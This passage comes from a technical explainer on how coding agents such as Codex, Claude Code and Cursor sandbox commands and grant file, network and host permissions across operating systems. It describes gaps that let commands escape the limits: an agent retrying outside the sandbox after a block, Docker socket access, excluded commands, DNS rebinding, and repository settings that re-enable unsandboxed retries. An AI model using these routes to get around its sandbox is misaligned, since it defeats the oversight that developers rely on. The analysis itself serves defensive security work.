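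In the set notation, a command that starts with (R, W, H) and gets approval for the additions (Rₐ, Wₐ, Hₐ) runs with

(R ∪ Rₐ, W ∪ Wₐ, H ∪ Hₐ)

For the Rust program, Wₐ would be Cargo's cache. Hₐ should be the registry's two hosts, but in March it was probably every host, because Codex stored the network part of such a request as only true or false. Even so, after an approval the sandbox would have blocked writes to the rest of the developer's files, whereas an escalation allows them.

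The narrower request helps only if the model uses it. Two days after the form gained a network part, the revised instructions for blocked downloads still directed the model to `require_escalated`. This was probably partly because Hurd put the new request behind a feature switch, so many users would not have had it.

The `request_permissions` tool lets the model request access separately from the command that will use it. *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026), change #13092 of 8 March, describes the sequence. The model calls the tool with a list of permissions. Codex pauses the call, gives it an identifier, and passes the request to the client (the terminal, desktop app or editor that the user sees). The client returns the approved subset, and the call resumes.

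The client can grant a subset of the permissions the model requests. If the model asks for network access and write access to two directories, the client can grant network access and write access to only one of them. An escalation can only be approved or refused as a whole. After a partial grant, the model has to work out what it can still do, and a command may fail later because it needs a permission the user withheld.

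On 9 March, Hurd's *Persist request_permission data across turns* (#14009) let granted permissions last for a session. Hurd had not yet decided whether Codex also needed approvals that expire within a turn. A session grant reduces the number of approval prompts, but it gives the permission to every later command that runs under it, much as the `network_access` setting does. By the end of April, the code had separate grants for a command, a turn and a session.

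Users can also choose which kinds of request reach them. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, as of April 2026, describes a granular approval policy with separate switches for `sandbox_approval`, `request_permissions` and `skill_approval`, among others. Codex rejects requests in any category the user turns off. If `sandbox_approval` covers escalations, as its name suggests, a user could turn it off to refuse every request to leave the sandbox and still answer requests for particular permissions. This may be the most useful setting in Codex for someone worried about all-or-nothing approvals, although turning off `sandbox_approval` might also block requests for additional permissions for single commands.

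A host prompt doesn't depend on a decision by the model. When a command tries to connect to a host that the policy doesn't allow, Codex asks the user whether to allow that host and port. To ask, Codex needs the name of the host, which it gets through the filtering proxy. With the default settings, the proxy isn't running and the program gets an error, which is probably why the Cargo download led to an escalation instead of a host prompt.

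According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.167.0, released on 5 November, fixed these prompts so that they close when the request behind them ends. It also made simultaneous requests to the same endpoint prompt one at a time. Package managers often open several connections at once, so a single download could otherwise produce several identical prompts, which encourages people to approve without reading.

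### What profiles leave out

Permission profiles don't govern approved escalations, so approving one would lift even the `~/.ssh` rule in `rust-app`. OpenAI also excludes app connectors, browser and computer control, Codex cloud, and MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) from profiles. Each of these has its own controls, so denying a host in a profile doesn't stop the agent from reaching it through a browser tool.

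A profile is useful mainly because it can make an escalation unnecessary. With `rust-app` selected, the download should work the first time, without an escalation request. If a later dependency comes from a third host, the escalation request may again be broad.

In June 2026, OpenAI recommended handling specific exceptions differently, with rules that let commands beginning with certain text run outside the sandbox. The documentation calls this "often a better fit than broadly expanding access", which is true if the alternative is to open the network for every command. But if a command needs two known hosts, adding them to a profile grants much less access than exempting the command from every limit.

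Profiles also don't combine with the older settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, or the user starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option, Codex applies the older settings and ignores `default_permissions`. A single leftover line can therefore switch off all of `rust-app`, including its rule about private keys, and return the session to a mode that can read most of the disk. Administrators can prevent this with a managed list of allowed profiles. Codex then uses profiles and rejects any that aren't on the list, so administrators can block `:danger-full-access` by leaving it out.

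The July documentation described profiles as still in beta and warned that they might change. They had already changed since the March version, with `none` becoming `deny` and `:project_roots`, the name for project directories, becoming `:workspace_roots`. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, presents profiles as a replacement for the "older coarse sandbox modes" and advises readers to check the disclaimer first. The replacement was still far from complete in September, when the standard mode used the older settings and OpenAI pointed to profiles only for technical details.

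Work on profiles continued through the autumn. Version 0.170.0, which Releasebot dates to 18 November 2026, updated the sandbox documentation to explain them and removed the old function for setting a `SandboxPolicy` in the configuration code. Its release notes don't announce an end to the beta. The release also fixed a bug in which permission updates and child threads, the separate conversations an agent starts for subtasks, could lose existing sandbox restrictions. In February, Bolin had fixed the same kind of error for skill scripts, where Codex could lose a limit when passing permissions from one part of the program to another.

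## Why narrow permissions are hard to write and enforce on Windows, macOS and Linux

Recording a narrow permission is easier than enforcing it. If a policy allows access to one cache directory and two hosts, Codex has to turn it into rules that the operating system applies to one command and its child processes, without affecting the developer's other programs. macOS and Linux come with tools for much of this work. Windows has no close equivalent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox there after rejecting several simpler designs.

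### Windows tools that didn't fit

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, and he first looked at Windows' built-in isolation tools.

AppContainer gives an app a fixed set of capabilities. The boundary is strong, but the developer has to know beforehand what the app will need. Nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, because it may run a shell, Git, Python, a package manager and any other tool it finds useful. An early experimental version of the Codex sandbox borrowed from AppContainer, according to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, but Wiesen concluded that AppContainer suited a much narrower kind of program.

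Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It isolates programs better, but Codex needs to work directly on the developer's project, tools and settings, which are all outside it. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Windows assigns files and processes a low, medium or high integrity level, and a low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file. Codex could have run commands at the low level and relabeled the workspace to match, but then every low-integrity process on the computer could have written to the project, not just the agent's commands.

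### File limits without administrator rights

Wiesen's first working design, the "unelevated" sandbox, needs no administrator rights. It depends on two Windows features, security identifiers (SIDs) and write-restricted tokens. A SID is an identity that Windows attaches permissions to, and a program can create one that belongs to no real user. A write-restricted token makes Windows check each write twice, first against the user's own permissions and then against a short list of SIDs attached to the process.

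Codex creates a SID named `sandbox-write` and adds it to that list. It edits the workspace's access control list, the record of who can use a file or folder, so that `sandbox-write` can write there but not in `.git`, `.codex` or `.agents`. When a command writes to the workspace outside those folders, both checks pass. When it tries to write to the developer's Documents folder, the second check normally fails and Windows blocks the write.

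This gives Codex precise control over writing, but the permissions are stored on the disk. To let one command write to another directory, Codex has to edit the access control lists of files, which can be slow in a large project. On macOS it only has to generate a different profile for the next command.

The list of SIDs also includes Everyone, a built-in Windows group. If a folder already lets Everyone write to it, both checks pass and the sandbox can't protect the folder. Codex looks for such folders and warns the user, who has to correct the permissions. The later version of the sandbox uses the same list.

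The network limit was much weaker. Many programs get their proxy settings from environment variables, and Codex pointed those variables at an address where nothing was listening. Git and most package managers would then fail, and the user would get a prompt. But a program that ignored the variables could still connect. Wiesen calls this block "advisory" and notes that many harmless programs would have bypassed it too.

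### Separate accounts for the firewall

Windows Firewall can block connections properly, but usually only an administrator can add rules. Each rule also needs a criterion for which connections to match, and Wiesen found no suitable one.

| What a firewall rule could match | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| the `sandbox-write` SID | the firewall can't match this kind of identity |
| the user | the commands ran as the developer, so the rule would block the developer's own programs |
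| the program file | blocking Python for the agent would block it for the developer |
| the port or address | the rule would block one kind of traffic for every program |

He solved this by running the agent's commands under separate user accounts. The "elevated" sandbox requests administrator approval during setup and creates two local users. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) describes `CodexSandboxOnline` as the account for commands whose permission profile grants network access. OpenAI had added a prompt for this setup by early January 2026.

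Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder, so the new accounts couldn't read the developer's. Codex gives up this useful limit because it is designed to give sandboxed commands the same read access as the developer. Its setup lets the new accounts read the developer's profile folder, the program folders and other common locations. If a command still can't read a folder, the user can add it for the session with `/sandbox-add-read-dir`, which, unlike an escalation, leaves the other limits in place.

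According to OpenAI's *Windows*, the setup can fail because the user declines the administrator prompt, or because company policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of logon that the sandbox accounts need. Codex can then switch to the unelevated version.

| | Elevated | Unelevated |
|---|---|---|
| Account | one of two that Codex creates | the developer's own, with a restricted token |
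| Limit on writing | access control lists | access control lists |
| Network turned off | firewall rule | environment settings that a program can ignore |
| Administrator approval | required for setup | not required |

A tightly managed company laptop may get the weaker network limit because the company's security policy prevents Codex from installing the stronger one.

Even with the elevated sandbox on Windows, using two accounts only lets the firewall block all network access or leave it open. Allowing a single host requires an additional mechanism, as it does on macOS and Linux.

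### What macOS and Linux can enforce

macOS and Linux make it easier to apply limits to one command, but their tools have gaps too. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined how Microsoft eXecution Containers (MXC) use several of them. MXC is a toolkit that takes one sandbox policy and translates it into the native rules of Windows, macOS or Linux. Microsoft released an early preview in June 2026.

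On macOS, MXC writes a Seatbelt profile that denies everything by default, then allows reading or writing in particular folders. It lists denied paths last because later rules override earlier ones. Seatbelt's network rules are much less precise. According to a comment in MXC's code, a rule for remote connections can specify any destination or the local computer, but not a particular host.

On Linux, MXC uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only, then makes the chosen directories writable and hides denied ones behind empty directories. Bubblewrap can turn a command's network access off or leave it fully open, but it can't allow or block particular hosts.

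The Linux kernel features seccomp and Landlock can't limit a program's network access to particular hosts. A seccomp filter can't read the part of a program's memory that holds the destination address, so it can't allow one address and block another. In newer kernels, Landlock can restrict network access by port number, but not by host.

Exceptions to file rules are also hard to write in Landlock. A rule that grants access to a directory covers everything under it, and a separate rule can't remove access to one subdirectory. This is probably why Codex, which uses Landlock as a fallback on Linux, refuses some policies that mix open and closed folders. Some containers block kernel features that bubblewrap needs, which can force Codex to use the fallback.

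### Turning host names into something enforceable

Developers know a download site by its name, such as `pypi.org`, but a program looks up that name and connects to a numeric address. A large service may use many addresses and change them often, and unrelated sites may share one address. A firewall rule based on addresses could therefore stop working without warning or allow sites the developer never meant to include.

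A filtering proxy avoids this because programs send it the host name. Environment variables direct programs to Codex's proxy, which returns an error when the user's rules don't allow a host. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) lists specific reasons for these errors, such as `blocked-by-allowlist`, which are more useful than a failed lookup.

The operating system still has to block every route except the one to the proxy, or a program that ignores the environment variables gets unfiltered access. In June 2026, Holmwood found that programs on Linux could bypass MXC's proxy by opening their own connections. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes based on Microsoft's documentation, reports that by October a program that ignored the proxy on Linux or macOS could not connect to anything. Seatbelt's limited network rules can block the other routes, because a program needs to reach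 only the local computer to use a proxy there.

Blocking connections that bypass the proxy breaks some legitimate programs. A database client may use its own protocol and not support proxies. Docker's agent sandboxes also use a filtering proxy and block direct connections to external services. Codex's proxy accepts SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol, but that helps only if the program supports it. If it doesn't, adding the destination host to the allowlist won't make the connection work, and the user may have to open the network or run the command outside the sandbox.

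#### Names that lead to private addresses

An allowed domain name can resolve to an address on the developer's own computer or office network, where some services trust any local connection. Codex blocks such connections by default, and it also blocks a connection if the name lookup fails or times out.

This can block a legitimate download. Suppose a company keeps an internal copy of a package registry at `packages.example.com`, which resolves to a private address. The user has to add the name to the list and also set `allow_local_binding = true`, which turns off the private-address check for every allowed name in the profile, even though the command needs only one internal host.

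An attack called DNS rebinding can also get past the check. A hostile name server returns a public address when Codex checks the name and a private one when the program connects. To prevent this completely, the proxy would have to connect only to the address it had checked. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" and recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network if hostile name servers are a concern.

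#### Hosts that serve many things

Some hosts, such as `github.com`, serve packages a build needs but also let anyone upload files, so allowing the whole host can let data leave the sandbox. To allow one project's releases and block the rest, a proxy would have to read the path of each request, which includes the repository's name. HTTPS encrypts the path, so the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic first.

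Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to its cloud sandboxes, describes rules for particular paths and request methods, and a setting for full traffic inspection. Codex's proxy has a "limited" mode that allows only methods normally used for reading, but its documentation contradicts itself about how this mode handles HTTPS. One passage says the proxy blocks HTTPS unless it can decrypt it, and another says the limit on methods doesn't apply to HTTPS. Most package downloads use HTTPS, so unless decryption is on, the mode either blocks them or gives little protection.

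A proxy that decrypts traffic can read any passwords and access tokens in it, and programs that don't trust the proxy's certificate will fail.

### Files that match a pattern

File rules can be hard to translate too. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to search for files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before it starts the sandbox. Bubblewrap hides particular paths, and Windows attaches permissions to particular files and folders, so neither can apply a filename pattern directly. OpenAI doesn't mention a search on macOS, probably because Seatbelt rules can contain patterns.

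The search can take a long time in a project with many dependencies, so the `glob_scan_max_depth` setting limits how many levels of directories are searched. At the depth of 3 used in OpenAI's example, a password file six directories down would remain readable even though it matches the pattern. Raising the limit enough to find the file could delay the start of the sandbox.

Codex records the matches before the sandbox starts, so it misses a `.env` file created while a command is running. If the command created the file, hiding it would achieve little, because the command already had the contents. The greater risk is that a developer saves a password in a new file while a sandboxed test server is running. Codex may find the file when it searches again before the next command, but the server could read it in the meantime.

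The pattern also misses `.env.local`, a common name for the same kind of file. Denying access to a whole directory is more reliable because the rule also covers files added later, but it works only if the project keeps all its secrets in that directory.

Temporary file permissions also need to be cleaned up. One of MXC's Windows modes, like the Codex sandbox, edits access control lists on the developer's files. According to Holmwood, it records its changes so that it can undo them when the command ends, or at the next start if the program crashed. An approval that lasts for one command is therefore harder to provide on Windows than it might seem from the prompt.

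### A policy for one package installation

Even if the operating system could enforce every rule, someone would still have to know which rules to write. Suppose a user asks an agent to add an image-processing library to a Node.js project, and the agent uses npm, the standard package manager. A careful developer could write the middle column of this table in advance, but might learn about the last column only after the installation fails.

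| | First draft | Possible later needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | the project, Node.js, system libraries | a compiler and Python |
| Write | the project, npm's cache | the build tool's cache |
| Hosts | `registry.npmjs.org` | `github.com` and its download host, or `nodejs.org` |
| Deny | SSH keys, `.env` files | possibly npm's settings file |

The registry provides the package, but the library also needs a part written in C++. The library's install script tries to download a compiled copy of that part from GitHub, which redirects the request to another host. If no copy exists for the developer's processor, or the sandbox blocks the download, the script may compile the code instead. That requires a compiler, files from `nodejs.org` and a second cache. Two developers installing the same library could therefore need different permissions.

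Allowing every host in the table would make the installation more likely to work, but no single run would need all of them. It would also allow `github.com` for the sake of one file.

The settings file is a harder problem. If the project uses private packages, the file may contain an access token that npm has to read. The install scripts run in the same sandbox as npm, so any policy for the whole command that lets npm read the token also lets the scripts read it.

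The agent could instead run two commands. The first would have access to the registry and the token, and would download the packages with install scripts turned off. The second would run the scripts without access to the network or the token. This is much safer, but this library's script would then have to compile the C++ code without downloading anything, so the developer would already need the compiler and the `nodejs.org` files. The narrower policy would therefore work only for some packages.

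Teams can share a general list instead of writing a new one for each installation. For example, Apache Magpie's network gateway for agents allows GitHub, Google's APIs, the Python package registry and vulnerability registries by default, and denies the Apache Software Foundation's hosts, including its issue tracker. Users can add other hosts. A shared list greatly reduces approval prompts, but it lets each task reach hosts it doesn't need.

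Another way to find the right permissions is to watch the installation run. MXC's audit mode records what a program uses and writes a Windows policy from the record. But audit mode turns off the sandbox, so Microsoft warns users never to use it with untrusted code, which rules it out for the packages a developer would most want to limit. The record also covers only one run. If the script downloaded the ready-made file during that run, the policy wouldn't include the permissions it needs to compile the file instead.

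### When the system can't enforce a rule

If the operating system can't enforce a harness's rule, the harness can refuse to run the command or run it under a different policy. As of July 2026, OpenAI says that Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the policy. Codex also refuses unsupported combinations of file rules on Linux and in the unelevated Windows sandbox.

MXC was less consistent when it first appeared. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that GitHub's Copilot command-line tool adopted it. A user soon filed a bug report, *Docs present local sandbox capabilities (per-host filtering, cross-platform isolation) as working*. On macOS, setting a list of allowed hosts gave access to every host, and setting a list of blocked hosts caused an error. On Linux, when outbound access was off, the tool ignored the list of allowed hosts and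 blocked everything.

Unlike the Linux behavior, which was inconvenient, the macOS behavior was dangerous because a user who wrote a list to restrict the network got no restriction and no error. Holmwood found the same behavior in MXC's code. Microsoft warned at the time that some policies were "overly permissive" and that nobody should treat MXC profiles as security boundaries, but someone filling in the settings in Copilot could easily have missed the warning. By October, MXC rejected host rules on macOS and advised developers to put them in a proxy.

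Codex faced a similar choice when OpenAI began adding MXC as another Windows sandbox in September 2026. MXC can't stop a command from connecting to services on the same computer, which Codex normally blocks by default. According to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that reproduces an OpenAI engineer's change descriptions, Codex now allows those connections by default when it uses MXC's filtered networking. People who relied on the old default therefore get a looser limit. If the user's settings or company policy explicitly forbid the connections, Codex rejects the configuration.

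Refusing to run a command keeps the limits in place but leaves the task unfinished. If a container blocks the features that the Linux sandbox needs, OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. This setup can be reasonable if the container holds little of value, although OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials.

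Codex may also offer to retry an action without the sandbox after the sandbox blocks it. Under an August 2026 change, Codex blocks an edit to files on a remote computer if that computer can't enforce the requested sandbox. But if the remote sandbox denies access to a file, the user can approve a second attempt without the sandbox. This is less risky than running a shell command without the sandbox, because an edit specifies which files it will change, but the approval still removes the whole sandbox instead of allowing access only to the denied file.

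## Claude Code: separate limits with a retry outside the sandbox

Claude Code's filtering proxy runs whenever its sandbox is on, so unlike Codex, Claude Code can prompt the user about a single blocked host without extra setup. Alternatively, Claude, Anthropic's model, can rerun the failed command outside the sandbox.

The sandbox is off by default, but a developer can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows). Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when it runs directly on Windows or when the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing. A user can set `failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

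### What the sandbox limits

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Some files in the working directory stay read-only even if the user lists them as writable. These include Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, and the hooks and configuration in `.git`. Unlike Codex, Claude Code doesn't block writes to the whole `.git` directory, so an ordinary commit should work inside the sandbox.

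Sandboxed commands can read nearly everything, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. The user has to list each file or environment variable and choose how to protect it. `deny` hides the credential. `mask` gives the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when the command sends a request to an approved host.

Masking helps with the earlier npm problem, where install scripts can read npm's access token. If the token is in a masked environment variable, npm can still log in to the registry, but neither npm nor the scripts can read the real token. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the substitution, and Anthropic calls the decryption feature experimental. A script could presumably still send the registry a request and have the proxy add the token, so masking does more to prevent theft of the token than misuse of it.

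The list of allowed hosts starts empty. The file and network limits are separate, so a user can turn off only the file limits with `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`. Commands can then write anywhere but reach only the allowed hosts, a combination that Codex's older modes did not offer. Anthropic warns that a command could use this write access to widen its own permissions later.

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. If a user hides a password file from sandboxed commands with `denyRead`, the Read tool can still open it unless a permission rule forbids that. The sandbox's host list doesn't restrict the WebFetch tool either. Local MCP servers have the developer's full access, as do hooks, the commands that Claude Code runs at set moments.

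For this reason, Anthropic said in November 2026 that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs. It suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is a separate package that applies the same kind of limits to an entire program.

### Two routes for one download

In the earlier Rust example, Cargo needs access to two hosts and a cache directory outside the workspace. Suppose the developer has turned on the sandbox and uses Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions.

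When Cargo contacts the index, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the host. "Yes" allows it for the rest of the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" also covers future sessions, but Claude Code saves that answer as a permission rule for WebFetch, so Claude can then also fetch pages from the host without asking. Claude Code prompts again when Cargo needs the second host.

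The cache is harder to allow because Anthropic describes no similar prompt for when a sandboxed command tries to write to a directory. The developer can add the cache to the `allowWrite` setting, and the change applies to the next command, but a developer who doesn't know about the setting sees only a failed download.

The other route starts with that failure. Claude reads the error and may rerun the command with a parameter named `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". This title is more informative than the question in Codex's escalation example, but the developer still has to know what "unsandboxed" implies.

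If the sandbox starts with (R, W, H), the narrow route gives Cargo

(R, W ∪ {cache}, H ∪ {index host, package host})

while the retry replaces all three sets with everything the developer's account can use.

| | Host approvals and `allowWrite` | Retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | same as before | everything the developer can read |
| Writable paths | one more directory | everything the developer can write |
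| Reachable hosts | two | any |
| Credentials hidden by sandbox settings | still hidden | available again |
| What the user has to do | answer two prompts and edit a setting | answer one prompt |
| How long it lasts | hosts for the session or longer, directory until the user removes it | one run |

Claude Code's credential settings apply only to sandboxed commands, so a retry outside the sandbox can expose the real token to the package's build scripts. A developer who hid the token because of such scripts would undo that protection by approving a download.

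The narrow route has a drawback too, because every later command in the session can reach the two hosts. Auto mode, in which a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, reduces this exposure. Since version 2.1.271, Claude can attach a list of hosts to a single command in auto mode, and the classifier reviews the command and list together. Its approval opens those hosts for that command only, while the user's approval lasts for the session. If the command tries a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code refuses the connection and reports the host to Claude, which can then rerun the command with that host added. But the list can't include directories, so a package manager with a cache outside the workspace could still need the retry outside the sandbox.

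### When a host approval can't help

Some commands fail inside the sandbox even when the user has allowed the host they need. Database clients that don't support proxies, mentioned earlier, are one example. On macOS, Git can't use SSH, and some tools written in Go can't verify a site's certificate. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a server already running on the same computer. Retrying outside the sandbox is the quickest fix in these cases, but it gives the command far more access than it needs.

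A blocked file write can also lead to the retry. `git merge` fails if it has to replace a file that the sandbox protects, and Anthropic advises approving the retry or running the command in another terminal. The merge only needs to write one local file, but the approved retry can also connect to any host.

Anthropic has changed its description of when the retry applies. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed a host the user hasn't allowed as one reason for the retry. By October, the example was a tool that doesn't work with the sandbox, and Anthropic stressed that a command contacting a new host stays inside the sandbox. But Claude can still choose the retry after a blocked connection, so the model partly decides between the two routes, as it does in Codex.

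### Who answers the request

The June documentation stated that a retry "requires your approval". By October this was true only in some permission modes. The table combines Anthropic's October account of retries with its November settings reference, which covers new hosts. It leaves out plan mode, which has its own rules, and assumes the user has set no rules that change the answer.

| Permission mode | Sandboxed command contacts a new host | Claude retries outside the sandbox |
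|---|---|---|
| Manual, `acceptEdits` | the user decides | the user decides |
| Auto | the classifier reviews hosts listed with the command | the classifier reviews the command |
| `dontAsk` | refused | refused |
| `bypassPermissions` | allowed | runs with no prompt |

Many users are in auto mode without having chosen it. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the default mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a third-party guide, reports that a 28 September release made it the default on every plan. A developer who keeps the default settings may therefore never be asked whether a command should run outside the sandbox.

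Anthropic says the classifier evaluates the "underlying command". That could be a weak check for a package installation, because `cargo build` is the same command inside and outside the sandbox, and it doesn't show what the dependencies' build scripts can do in each case.

An existing rule can also approve the retry. Suppose a developer has a rule, `Bash(curl *)`, that lets the download tool `curl` run without a prompt. The developer may have accepted this rule because the sandbox would limit what `curl` could do. If the sandbox then blocks a `curl` command and Claude retries it outside, the same rule approves the retry, and `curl` runs without the sandbox's limits and without a prompt.

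The user can add an ask rule for the parameter itself, `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which makes Claude Code prompt before any Bash retry outside the sandbox, including in auto and `bypassPermissions` modes. The ask rule takes precedence over a matching allow rule. It probably suits anyone who wants to keep the retry but know when it happens. The `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting also restores the prompt in those two modes for retries that need approval.

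Another setting, auto-allow, lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox restricts what they can do. According to Claude World, a third-party site, version 2.1.34 fixed a flaw in which commands running outside the sandbox could skip a user's ask rule while auto-allow was on. Those commands still needed a prompt because the sandbox wasn't restricting them.

### Excluding commands and turning off the retry

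A user who knows a tool won't work in the sandbox can list it in `excludedCommands`. Matching commands then run outside the sandbox on the first attempt, with no file or network limits. They still go through the ordinary permission flow, so in Manual mode a command that changes something triggers a prompt unless a rule allows it.

Claude Code runs a line outside the sandbox only if every command on it matches the list, so `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox if the list covers only `docker compose`. A line also stays in the sandbox if it changes directory or saves its output to a file. These conditions keep an exception for one tool from accidentally covering others, but they also make exclusions less reliable, since the same tool can work or fail depending on how Claude writes the line.

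An exclusion can grant more access than the developer intended. If a developer on macOS excludes `git push` so that it can use SSH, the command can reach any host, including those not on the allowed list. If the developer excludes a database script stored in the workspace, Claude can edit the script and then run it with full access. Anthropic's example pairs such an exclusion with an ask rule, so that the developer can review the script before each run. Anthropic calls exclusion "a convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends `allowWrite` for a tool that only needs another directory.

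Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off the retry by making Claude Code ignore `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. This setting appears in the menu as strict sandbox mode. Host prompts still work, so the Rust program can get its dependency if the developer makes Cargo's cache writable.

The drawback is that some commands fail no matter which narrow permission the developer grants. If a merge has to replace a protected file, Claude can't offer to rerun it, and the developer has to run it by hand. A database client needs an entry in `excludedCommands` before Claude can use it. This is manageable for a team that uses the same few tools every day, but it will interrupt work with unfamiliar ones, especially in a long unattended session.

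Strict mode also has gaps. It doesn't affect `excludedCommands`, and if the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is also on. Before version 2.1.285, the project settings file in a downloaded repository could turn the retry back on even if the user's own settings had turned it off.

A newer gap involves mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. Processes that a mod starts run outside the shell sandbox. Anthropic said in its release notes for 9 November 2026 that mods written by Claude now turn on without user approval in auto and bypass modes, even if a company's managed settings have `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false`. That setting covers only shell commands, though an administrator could easily assume it stops anything Claude writes from running outside the sandbox.

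### Docker's socket

A command with access to Docker's socket can get around the file limits even while the sandbox stays on. Docker runs programs in containers, which a background service called the Docker daemon creates and manages. The `docker` command sends requests to the daemon through a Unix socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. The daemon was running before Claude's command started, so it isn't a child of that command and doesn't inherit its limits.

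Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use this socket effectively gives it access to the host system, meaning the developer's computer outside the sandbox. The sandbox still stops the command from opening a forbidden file directly, but the command can now control a service that has its own access to the computer's files. The operating system applies the service's permissions to whatever the service does. On Linux the service usually runs with administrator rights, so its access can go beyond that of the developer's own account.

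In the three-set model, allowing the socket looks like adding a single path. If the daemon has access (R_D, W_D, H_D), though, the command's effective access could be as large as

(R ∪ R_D, W ∪ W_D, H ∪ H_D)

Calculating a grant's excess privilege therefore requires knowing what a socket connects to. A prompt or setting that shows only the socket's path omits this information.

On macOS, a user can allow particular Unix sockets with `allowUnixSockets`. On Linux, the seccomp filter can't distinguish between individual sockets, so the only way to allow one is `allowAllUnixSockets`, which allows every Unix socket on the computer. The filter is also an optional package, and without it Claude Code's sandbox doesn't block calls to Unix sockets, although `/sandbox` reports that the filter is missing.

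Anthropic says that `docker` doesn't work in the sandbox and tells users to exclude the commands they need. In June 2026 it suggested the pattern `docker *`, which covers everything the tool can do. By October it suggested `docker compose *`, which covers only the commands for starting and managing groups of containers. That is an improvement, but Docker Compose reads its instructions from a file that is often in the workspace, where Claude can edit it, so a user who excludes the command is also trusting whatever that file contains when the command runs.

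macOS has a similar link for opening a browser. Sandboxed programs can't do this by default because it relies on Apple Events, the messages that macOS programs use to control one another. The `allowAppleEvents` setting permits them, but it also lets a sandboxed command launch other applications outside the sandbox.

### The 84% reduction in prompts

Anthropic reported the 84% reduction in permission prompts mentioned earlier, but didn't publish how many users or commands it measured, over what period, or how it made the comparison.

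The number of prompts was high to begin with, because Claude Code at the time asked before changing files and before running most commands, except a few simple ones such as `echo` and `cat`. Many of the prompts that disappeared were probably for routine work such as running tests, which a sandbox can easily contain. The remaining prompts matter more for safety, but the figure doesn't separate requests to reach a single host from requests to leave the sandbox.

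The size of the reduction in prompts doesn't support Anthropic's claim that sandboxing reduces them "safely", because `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly all prompts and adds no protection. Fewer prompts might still make people safer by reducing approval fatigue, but testing that would require counting the harmful commands people approved with and without the sandbox.

The figure also describes an older version of Claude Code. The reduction depends on letting sandboxed commands run without a prompt, and since version 2.1.324 Claude Code does this only if the user turns on auto-allow. A developer who turns on the sandbox in Manual mode and leaves auto-allow off would get the usual prompts for commands, plus new ones about hosts.

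## Cursor and Zed: approval prompts that name the permission

Cursor and Zed are code editors with built-in agents. When a command needs something the sandbox forbids, either agent can request a named kind of access or ask to leave the sandbox. Cursor's agent can ask for "network", while Zed's can ask for a specific host, such as `github.com`.

### Cursor's sandbox.json and the model's requests

Cursor reads the limits for sandboxed commands from a file called `sandbox.json`. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, as of November 2026, a developer can keep one copy for all projects and another inside a single project. The file can add readable or writable directories and list hosts to allow or deny. This version allows no hosts:

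```json
{
  "networkPolicy": { "default": "deny", "allow": [] }
}
```

Cursor combines the directories and allowed hosts from both copies, so a downloaded project can add to the developer's own list. Cursor prevents sandboxed commands from editing the file.

A separate setting determines whether other hosts are open too. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three network modes, which allow only the hosts in `sandbox.json`, those hosts plus Cursor's built-in list, or every host. The policy above therefore blocks everything only in the first mode. The second mode is the default, and its built-in list of nearly 100 entries includes the two hosts Cargo needs for the earlier Rust example, so that download should work without approval. But every sandboxed command can then also reach `github.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and other hosts that do much more than serve packages.

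The model can request more access for one command through a parameter named `required_permissions`. Its values in 2026 included `network`, `full_network` and `all`, none of which names a host. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a forum thread from May, a user asked the agent to run `curl apache.org`. The host was on the built-in list, but Cursor still prompted.

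According to a reply on behalf of Cursor's team, Cursor makes two checks. Before a command runs, it compares the model's request with the policy. The model had requested general network access, which is broader than any list of hosts, so Cursor needed approval. The second check applies the host list, but only to connections that a sandboxed command makes. If the model had requested nothing, the command could have reached `apache.org` without a prompt.

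### What an approved network request opens

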